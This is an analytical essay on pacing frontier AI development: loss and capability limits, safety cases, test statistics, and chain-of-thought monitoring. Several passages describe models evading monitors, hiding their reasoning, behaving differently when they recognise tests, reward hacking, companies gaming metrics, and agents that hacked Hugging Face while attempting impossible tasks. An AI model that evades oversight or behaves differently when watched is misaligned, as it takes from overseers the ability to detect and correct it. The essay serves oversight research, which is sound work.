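Raw loss and perplexity figures aren't comparable across companies, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 and its tokens average 4.0 bytes of text, while model B has a loss of 2.2 and its tokens average 4.5 bytes. A has the lower perplexity, at 7.4 against B's 9.0, but B's tokens cover more text. Dividing each loss by the bytes per token, and then by ln 2 to convert to bits, gives 0.72 bits per byte for A and 0.71 for B, so B is the better predictor.

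The forum writer Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit on loss per token that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is not hard. That is true if everyone also uses the same test text, but companies may be reluctant to agree on one. If a company published the text, models might also be trained on it.

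### What the two curves show

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest released model, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

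Pretraining loss fell unevenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar losses. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and models that reason before answering.

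It is uncertain how far the sharp bend can be trusted. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI may also have changed how it splits text into tokens without correcting for the change. That could distort the early part of the curve, but it can't explain a bend in 2026. The test text is also all code, which is a more relevant concern because a company that put more code into its training data would lower this loss without improving everything else by as much.

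Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Three unreleased models from August, September and November reached 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. Comparing these figures with OpenAI's would be misleading. Anthropic's are about a third as large, and a difference in tokens alone could hardly explain that, so the test text or the unit probably differs too.

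机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as dropping sharply in 2026, which seems too strong. Loss fell at a rate of about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. The decline sped up about twofold at Anthropic, compared with sevenfold at OpenAI, so a regulator with only OpenAI's curve would have formed a rather different idea of what happened in 2026.

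### Pachocki's case for a limit on loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of text. A program that predicts the next token well can store the text in fewer bits, so compression and prediction are equivalent. On this view, new abilities come mainly from better compression, so the model's prediction loss summarises broad capability in one number. It also doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and an unusually low loss is a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

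Pachocki adds that the measure works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". This is an advantage because if AI agents discover a much more efficient way to train, the improvement will show up in loss but not in training compute.

He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, so in that window the model is about as unsure of the next piece of OpenAI's code as of a coin toss. OpenAI's November model had a loss of 0.732. If loss kept falling at the 2026 rate, OpenAI would enter the window around February 2027 and leave it around the end of March. At the older rate, it would not enter until 2028. The extrapolation is fragile, but it shows a limit in this range could apply within months.

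Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them. He also proposes a first "common limit", based on perplexity and other measurements, which nobody would cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the software that monitors models' written reasoning.

Choosing a loss limit would be hard, because people know only in hindsight which abilities go with which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart. Loss is also an average over many tokens, most of them easy to predict, and a dangerous skill may affect very few of them.

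### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and calls loss "an excellent research tool", but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The measure's most important limitation is that it ignores everything after pretraining. These figures, which 机器之心 reports from the two companies' charts, show how much that leaves out. Losses are comparable only within a company. The AECI scores are not strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the versions available to the public.

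| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
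| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by more than 15 points in capability. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) highlights Kaplan's most awkward example, in which a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The two measures agree better for the newest models, but Anthropic's August model still has a slightly lower capability score than Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. METR also found that OpenAI's ECI scores did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as its loss did, so there seems to be no fixed conversion between the two.

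Kaplan's next objection is that the loss is easy to game. A developer could change how the training updates shrink near the end of a run, add a second training objective, or switch to a method that doesn't directly train the model to predict the next token. It could also let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. Any of these can raise the measured loss without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning, and customers wouldn't complain because they don't buy models for their low loss. But to look weak on a capability index, a company has to sell a worse product or lie about its scores, and auditors are more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

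Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. But Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to distort than most other measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages it on a particular text. Both views can be right, since companies have had no reason to sabotage their loss and a limit would give them one. An evaluator inside the company could choose the test text and require a standard way of finishing the run before measuring. That would prevent some of this manipulation, but a switch to a different kind of training would still be a problem.

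Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward a worse approach, applying much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for its behavior. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intense training can teach the model to maximize its score instead of doing what people meant, and there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also compared four models that went through post-training in the same period and found that those with larger, more capable base models behaved better. Their misalignment scores in an automated audit, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

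This is rather weak evidence for Kaplan's conclusion. The comparison mainly varies the base model, but the worry is about adding a lot more reinforcement learning to a small base model. Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary and that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could make its score look better than it should.

The evidence on the other side is about monitoring. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. If these trends continue, a stronger base model could hide more from the people checking it, which is the reason for Pachocki's milestone. Kaplan replies that monitoring models will improve too, and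 that restricting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning free is the greater risk. Nobody has measured which risk is greater, but a limit that covered both kinds of training would avoid having to choose between them.

Stein-Perlman has a more basic objection, which applies to the ECI as much as to loss. A limit on finished models still lets the company improve its algorithms. Those improvements accumulate as a software overhang that can be used as soon as the limit lifts or somebody steals it. He would rather restrict the research itself, preferably with compute caps. The objection is sound, but even a company under a compute cap needs a way to tell when its next model needs closer examination.

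### How much of the research AI leads

If the main fear is recursive self-improvement, another option is to measure it directly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish three kinds of figures: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute.

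For the research figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned a level on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

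In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

Of the candidates, this measure is the closest to the process that Amodei and Kaplan want to control. It is also the easiest to dispute, because Claude graded Claude's work and another company would divide its work into different tasks. A developer could lower its figure by requiring a person to approve steps that the AI had already decided, which might barely slow the work. The figure also changes so quickly that a company reporting twice a year could have seen it rise from almost zero to one quarter between reports.

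A share of tasks doesn't measure how much faster research is going, either. In November, on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI trends had each sped up once, about twofold, at different times. OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024, before coding agents were very useful. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and may be the same gain from reinforcement learning arriving later, rather than a result of Claude's help with research. The companies hold the best evidence on this question. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

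Anthropic's oversight figures cover two monitoring systems. One checks agents' actions before they happen and can block them. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that this system blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. The other reviews work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of the most serious reach a human reviewer.

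These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many dangerous actions the monitors miss. If every block was justified and the blocking system catches 90% of dangerous actions, about 2,400 got through in August. If it catches half, more than 21,000 did. A falling block rate could mean that agents are behaving better or that they have learned to avoid the monitor. Anthropic could narrow this down by planting actions it knows to be dangerous and counting how many the system stops.

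### Using several measures together

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three measures: a capability index taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved people remain. The monitoring tests have a weakness, because METR has found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. Embedded evaluators would also examine unreleased models. Kaplan would include Amodei's waiting period to leave time for the evaluations.

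Combining loss with a capability index makes sense because loss can be measured early but leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which the index captures later. The rule must specify whether crossing one limit triggers a checkpoint or whether a model must cross both. If the limits had been a loss below 0.88 on OpenAI's test text and an AECI score above 145, an either-limit rule would have triggered a checkpoint for GPT-4.5 on loss and for o3 on capability. A rule requiring both would have triggered none for either model, and a developer could avoid checkpoints indefinitely by distorting its loss.

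The either-or version is much harder to game, but it produces more false alarms. It would have required a checkpoint for GPT-4.5 but not for o1, which was more capable. How much false alarms matter depends on what the checkpoint requires. A week of extra testing would be a nuisance, but a six-month delay would give every company a strong reason to fight the rule.

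## Deciding what a developer must show before the next stage

A developer that crosses a limit on loss or capability has to stop, and what it must show before starting again determines whether the stop makes the next model any safer. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in December, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). He has only outlined what would let a company continue past that point, describing it as a milestone in monitoring.

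### Four kinds of evidence

Together, the 2026 proposals cover a model's alignment, its monitorability (how well people can tell what it is doing and why), its safeguards against misuse, and the security of its weights.

Alignment is the hardest of these to demonstrate. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) distinguishes goal alignment, which means that a model tries to accomplish the goal it was given, from value alignment, which means that it keeps to general principles, such as honesty, even when its objectives conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar. A developer can check goal alignment by setting ordinary tasks and comparing the results with the instructions. Value alignment is harder to check because it matters most in situations unlike those in training, and testers are unlikely to anticipate them all. Pachocki notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a rule against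 tricking people while doing other things that were plainly out of bounds. They would have passed a test that checked only whether they tricked people.

Evidence that a model can be monitored can partly make up for doubts about its alignment, because people who notice misbehaviour early may be able to stop it. Misuse safeguards are the refusals and filters that keep customers from getting help with, say, a cyberattack. Developers test these safeguards by paying people to try to get past them.

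Security evidence concerns the company rather than the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitors, so poor security undoes the other safeguards. Outside specialists can test security by trying to break in. Westover cites a case from October in which a cybersecurity start-up called Cathedral got inside Anthropic's systems uninvited. Anthropic said the intruders had not reached any weights, but a checkpoint that examined only the model would have missed the problem.

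A company doesn't need all four kinds of evidence at every stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) assigns sandboxing to research, alignment testing and close monitoring to internal deployment, and additional protection against large-scale misuse to external release. Waiting until external release to add the misuse protection makes sense, because customers have no access to the model before then. Waiting until internal deployment to test alignment is less convincing, because the Hugging Face attack happened during research. A checkpoint before a large reinforcement learning run should also require some evidence about alignment, even if most of it comes from the previous model or an early version of the new one.

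### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, based on this evidence, that a particular model is acceptably safe when used in a particular way. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them in decisions about developing models as well as deploying them, and took "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. The method places the burden of proof on the developer, who must explain why a model should go ahead before it does, whereas ordinary testing lets a model go ahead unless someone finds a fault.

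Suppose a company wants a new agent to do 100,000 coding tasks for its own staff. (All figures in this example are invented.) The company must first make a claim narrow enough for someone to prove it wrong. It might say that the agent will escape its sandbox undetected at most five times over those tasks.

The developer then needs an argument that connects the claim to things it can measure. An unnoticed escape requires the agent to make an attempt and the monitoring software to miss it. If both are rare, unnoticed escapes will be very rare.

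As evidence, the developer measured how often the agent tries to escape and how often the monitor catches it. The agent made no attempt in 3,000 test tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 1,000. Staff also planted 200 escape attempts in the agent's records, and the monitor caught 190 of them, or 95%. At these rates, 100,000 tasks might include as many as 100 attempts, and the monitor would miss five of them.

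Finally, somebody who did not write the case challenges it. This person might notice that all the test tasks were possible, whereas the Hugging Face agents often turned to hacking because their tasks were impossible. They might also ask whether staff had spelled out the plan in the agent's written reasoning when they planted the attempts. If so, the 95% figure is a poor guide to how often the monitor would catch an agent that doesn't write down its plan. A monitor that caught only half of the real attempts would miss 50 instead of five. The argument also holds only if attempts and misses are unrelated, but a capable agent might choose to act when the monitor is least likely to notice. The company would then have to run new tests, improve the monitor or make a smaller claim, for instance by giving the agent only work that needs no network connection.

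OpenAI adopted a version of this procedure after the summer's incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed.

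Under OpenAI's internal procedure, as described in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another staff member looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if it discovers something that invalidates the case, such as a new security hole.

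The automatic stop is probably the most useful of these, because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to interrupt an expensive run. OpenAI saw a warning sign weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the attack wasn't prevented. The vetoes may be weaker in practice, because everyone who holds one works for the company, and some of them are responsible for its research progress.

### What a clean test record can prove

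Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, and simple arithmetic limits how much they can prove. Suppose a model goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which equals 5% when p is 0.00994, or just under 1%. With any higher rate, a clean record would turn up less than one time in 20, so a tester can rule those rates out with 95% confidence. The tester can't rule out a rate of 0.9%. If customers then used the model a million times, up to about 10,000 failures would still be consistent with the perfect test record.

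Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. By this rule, 3,000 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent, and in AI tests they often aren't. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, the model may behave the same way in all ten versions. The 300 trials then provide about as much evidence as 30, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

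Failures that testing misses matter far more when they could cause severe harm than when they produce clumsy replies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer can't run enough trials to show that harm on this scale will not happen even once. The safety case therefore has to give reasons why the model could not cause it, for example that the model lacks a necessary skill or that somebody would stop it before it could complete the harmful act.

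#### When the model recognises the test

The limit of 1% also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. This assumption fails if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and never fails the ones it recognises. Only about 30 of the 300 trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Its failure rate in normal use could be close to 10%, or almost 100,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognised all the tests, the trials would give no evidence about its failure rate in normal use.

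Models that notice they are being tested and change their behaviour were a practical problem by 2026, when both Anthropic and METR found signs of this in recent models. 卜 reports that OpenAI's September guidelines require its teams to track this. One way is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses a model that notices and writes nothing down, so the measured rate is a minimum.

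Testers could make their scenarios more realistic or reuse tasks from ordinary work. Both should help, though a more capable model will be better at spotting what is still artificial. If a developer trains a model until it stops mentioning tests, the model may still recognize them.

#### When the tester gets too little out of the model

Tests for dangerous skills have the opposite difficulty. The reassuring result is that the model fails, but it may fail because the tester gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. If 300 attempts at a cyberattack fail, the tester has learned how the model performs with one set-up, but attackers may have a better one.

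Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Better training methods may also appear after the test, as they did between GPT-4o and o1. A test of GPT-4o would have badly underestimated what later training could achieve with a similar base model.

Set-up also affects tests of behaviour. OpenAI's models were far less likely to compromise infrastructure under ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software, so a good result there is weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a research sandbox. A checkpoint should require tests under the conditions in which the company plans to use the model.

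### Monitorability as a first criterion

If behaviour in tests can mislead, it would help to see the model's reasoning. OpenAI's leaders would tie their first limit to whether people can still monitor the models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from OpenAI, calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases.

The main method depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Another model can read this reasoning and raise an alarm. Pachocki explains that the reasoning can be revealing because OpenAI rewards the outcome during reinforcement learning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. When the company released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure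 to make it presentable.

#### A score for monitors

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, offers a way to score this. The researchers give a monitor examples of good and bad behaviour and multiply two rates:

score = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of harmless cases left alone)

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released its scoring code and most of its test datasets in April, so other companies and auditors could begin with the same test. A perfect monitor scores 1, one that flags by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

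Requiring only a minimum value of this score would be too loose, because very different monitors can have the same score. Suppose 100 of a million agent sessions are harmful. A monitor that flags 95% of the harmful sessions and passes 99% of the harmless ones scores 0.94. It catches 95 harmful sessions and raises about 10,000 false alarms. A monitor that flags 99% of the harmful sessions and passes 95% of the harmless ones has the same score, but it catches 99 harmful sessions and raises about 50,000 false alarms. A company with few reviewers would be better off with the first monitor. If a single missed case could be disastrous, the company should prefer the second and hire more reviewers. A rule should therefore set a separate minimum for each rate.

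#### Why monitoring is getting harder

OpenAI itself expects the method to weaken, and Pachocki gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. As pretraining improves, they can do more without writing anything down.

The evidence has become less reassuring over time. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they write in their chain of thought. Larger models were somewhat better, but control declined quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning, which suggested that ordinary development would keep the chain of thought trustworthy. In the November study, however, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase this control. The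 researchers describe control as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, and the effects of post-training may well depend on how a company does it. Even so, the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale.

The forum post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety report that accompanied the model, which found less incriminating information in Astra's chain of thought than in those of earlier models. The post reports seeing no promising backup plan and predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be unable to do the job OpenAI now uses it for. Pachocki is more hopeful and suggests training monitors that also read the network's internal numbers. He expects confidence in monitoring to become the main limit on general AI progress.

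#### What a passing test might look like

A workable test could start from OpenAI's score, with several additions. It should apply to whatever monitoring system the company uses, because the milestone Pachocki has in mind is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Outside evaluators should supply new cases, since companies can train on public ones. In some of those cases, the evaluators should instruct the model to do harm while avoiding detection, and the monitor should catch, say, 95% of the attempts. To show that catch rate with 95% confidence, the evaluators would need at least 59 such attempts with no misses, or 93 with one.

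The test should also measure what the model can do without written reasoning. If it can plan a serious attack that way, a monitor that reads only the reasoning can't detect the plan, however well the monitor scored on other tasks.

If passing this test is a condition for continuing, a company that fails will want to fix the result quickly, and the quickest fix is to train the model to write reasoning that the monitor handles well. OpenAI has tried to keep this pressure off the chain of thought, and it could produce a model that passes the test while hiding what matters. Evaluators would therefore have to examine how the company trained the model. Amodei's September essay already gives embedded evaluators the job of assessing training pipelines and processes as well as finished models.

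Monitorability has advantages as a first criterion because people can measure it now and it directly concerns their ability to intervene. However, it doesn't make a model behave well, and a warning from monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on it before the damage is done.

### The companies' own policies

The safety policies that leading companies began publishing in September 2023 already contain checkpoints of a sort. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to writing such a policy, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By the time of METR's overview, 12 had published one. The table shows three of these policies, in the versions whose terms are easiest to compare.

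| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, before February 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | AI Safety Levels, which rise with dangerous capabilities | Critical Capability Levels in areas such as weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and AI research |
| Required safeguards | At High, protection against misuse and theft before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Stricter security and misuse protection at each level | Security for the weights and a safety case before release; for advanced AI research abilities, also before large-scale internal use |
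| Who decides | An internal safety group recommends, company leaders decide and a board committee oversees | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |
| Promise to halt | Halt development at Critical until suitable safeguards exist | Pause training if safeguards fall behind; withdrawn in February 2026 | May put development on hold |

The companies' thresholds are fairly similar, and each company decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Their promises to halt differ more, and two of them became weaker. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in 2026 and withdrew its commitment to pause. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes that withdrawal to competitive pressure. Google DeepMind's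 promise was always conditional. Its September 2025 revision strengthened a different part of the policy by extending safety cases to some internal uses.

OpenAI's policy had its first serious test in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, experts said the models involved may have reached a category for which OpenAI's own rules required a temporary pause in development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). When OpenAI announced its training halts in August, it cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It announced GPT-6 Astra in September.

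The episode shows that an internal threshold can interrupt development, at least for a few weeks. It also shows the weakness of letting a company control the rule that restricts it. OpenAI judged whether the model had crossed the threshold, decided how much work to stop, and began rewriting the policy while applying it. Each decision may have been reasonable, but a competitor or a government had no way to require a different one.

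Anthropic reached a different conclusion in the same month. Axios reported that the company had published a 186-page report and said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Both positions could be right, because the two companies had different models and precautions. But without a common standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic was safer or had set itself an easier test.

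Existing law fills only part of this gap. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's and the European Union's rules. The framework applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the concern is that a model could circumvent oversight. Checkpoints during research remain largely voluntary. Pachocki wants to turn company policies into widely mandated "safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

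### Westover's objection and the replies to it

Westover thinks mandatory safety cases would currently be the wrong way to pace AI development. He imagines a magic box that could always determine whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm, which is far more than safety cases can do. Westover argues that relying on the box alone to pace development would still be a mistake, partly because a company that waits for its result may not be able to stop in time. Stopping late also makes international agreement harder, since nobody would know in advance when the pause was coming and there might be little time left to negotiate.

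If evidence of danger leads to a halt, a company has less reason to run tests in which its models might do something alarming, or to release models to people who might discover a problem. The public could then know less about what the best models can do.

Westover's more fundamental objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Any such case would rest on judgement, experts would disagree, and a lot of money would depend on the answer. Companies would then get approval and continue dangerously. Without clear standards, auditors might also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

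The easiest safety case for a developer to make has been that its model is too weak to do serious harm. The developer can no longer argue this once a model may have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. It has to show instead that the model won't do great damage even though it could, or that people would stop it. Showing that the model won't do damage depends heavily on tests that the model may recognise, and showing that people would stop it depends on monitoring, which OpenAI expects to get harder.

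A developer can partly answer the complaint about timing by moving the checkpoint earlier. OpenAI's guidelines apply before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues, well before deployment, and they cover containment as well as the model's behaviour. A safety case could also include protection against theft, which Westover says the usual safety case omits. But the developer has less evidence at an earlier checkpoint, which makes Westover's other objection harder to answer.

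Amodei's second essay, published the same day as Westover's critique, doesn't reply to it but gives the main reasons for the opposite view. Amodei believes the size of the risk depends on what developers do, including how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back. If so, delay alone does little, and a rule should reward the work that makes models safer. He therefore prefers capability thresholds tied to matching improvements in safety and security. A compute cap slows careful and careless companies by the same proportion, but under Amodei's rule a careful company should pass each threshold sooner. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

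Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful practice can make the risks very small, but he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems. That matters because a checkpoint only covers the next model. A company might be able to make a respectable case for a slightly stronger model even if it had no idea how to make one for superintelligence. The case for each new model would also use what people had learned from the last. Pachocki similarly proposes building up safety cases iteratively, and he points out that past advances in safety, including chain-of-thought monitoring, have come out of general AI research. But he agrees with Westover about the present pace, and he thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

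Westover's prediction that bad cases would win approval also depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer truly bears the burden of proof and nobody can make a convincing case, development stops. Westover acknowledges this possibility, and worries that a pause could last long enough for an adversary to build powerful AI first. So the objection is less to safety cases than to their judges, who might give way under pressure. The record so far gives some support to that fear. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it, and OpenAI announced Astra about a month after disclosing that Astra might be Critical.

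For now, Westover is probably right that safety cases shouldn't be the only brake on AI development. A government could also impose a fixed slowdown at once and relax it for a developer whose safety case convinced independent judges. This fits Westover's own plan, which combines an immediate slowdown with work on a science of risk assessment. Judges would then find it much easier to reject a weak case, because the developer could keep working at the slower pace instead of halting completely.

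## Setting the length of a stage and estimating the time it buys

If a slowdown takes effect without waiting for a safety case, its size has to be specified, and legislators would normally do this in days or as a share of compute. Neither figure equals the time gained. A company that waits 90 days before using its newest model for research may delay the next one by only 18 days, because its researchers keep using the previous model.

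### Three levers

The three levers (a delayed training run, a waiting period and a compute cap) each restrict a different input to AI research. Research needs ideas and code, which come from people and increasingly from AI models, and compute to test the ideas. A waiting period lowers the quality of the help from AI models. A compute cap reduces how much testing the company can do and how many AI agents it can run. A delayed training run doesn't immediately reduce the AI help or the compute, and only postpones the better model that the run would have produced.

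elifland and romeo also describe a freeze, which sets a capability level above which no model may do AI research. Under a 90-day wait, the permitted level keeps rising, three months behind the best model. Under a freeze it stays put until somebody raises it.

### Why a 90-day wait costs less than 90 days

Suppose a company's newest model makes its research 2.0 times as fast as people working unaided, and the model before it made research 1.6 times as fast. (These speeds are invented.) In 90 days with the newest model, the company would do 180 days' worth of unaided work. With the older one it does 144. The wait costs 36 days of unaided work, and once the company may use the newest model, it makes up that loss in 18 days. More generally:

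time lost = length of wait × (1 − older model's speed ÷ newer model's speed)

The company would lose the full 90 days only if research stopped altogether.

However, the losses add up when every new model has to wait. If each model is faster than the last by the same proportion, the company loses 18 days per model and is 90 days behind after five. The loss per model grows if the gap in speed between models widens. With speeds of ten and four, the same wait sets the company back 54 days. A waiting period therefore has its greatest effect late, when AI does most of the research and each new model is a much better researcher than the last.

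For now, losing AI help would slow a company only modestly. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. At that speed, a company that gave up all AI help for 90 days would lose only 37 days of progress, and one that kept its older models would lose less.

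Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for a smaller share of the acceleration. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to add compute to test them. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share below half. If the share were exactly half, AI would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.4, and 90 days without any AI would delay progress by 26 days. The calculation assumes that Anthropic responded to this incentive, which could be checked against the company's records. If Tadepalli is right, compute caps would remove more of the present acceleration than waiting periods would.

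Restricting research to older models also postpones the time when an AI could sabotage the research or train the next model to share its goals, as Lifland and colleagues point out in their August proposals. People have studied the newest model least, so a waiting period before it can work on its successor makes sense even if it hardly slows the work.

### Software overhang

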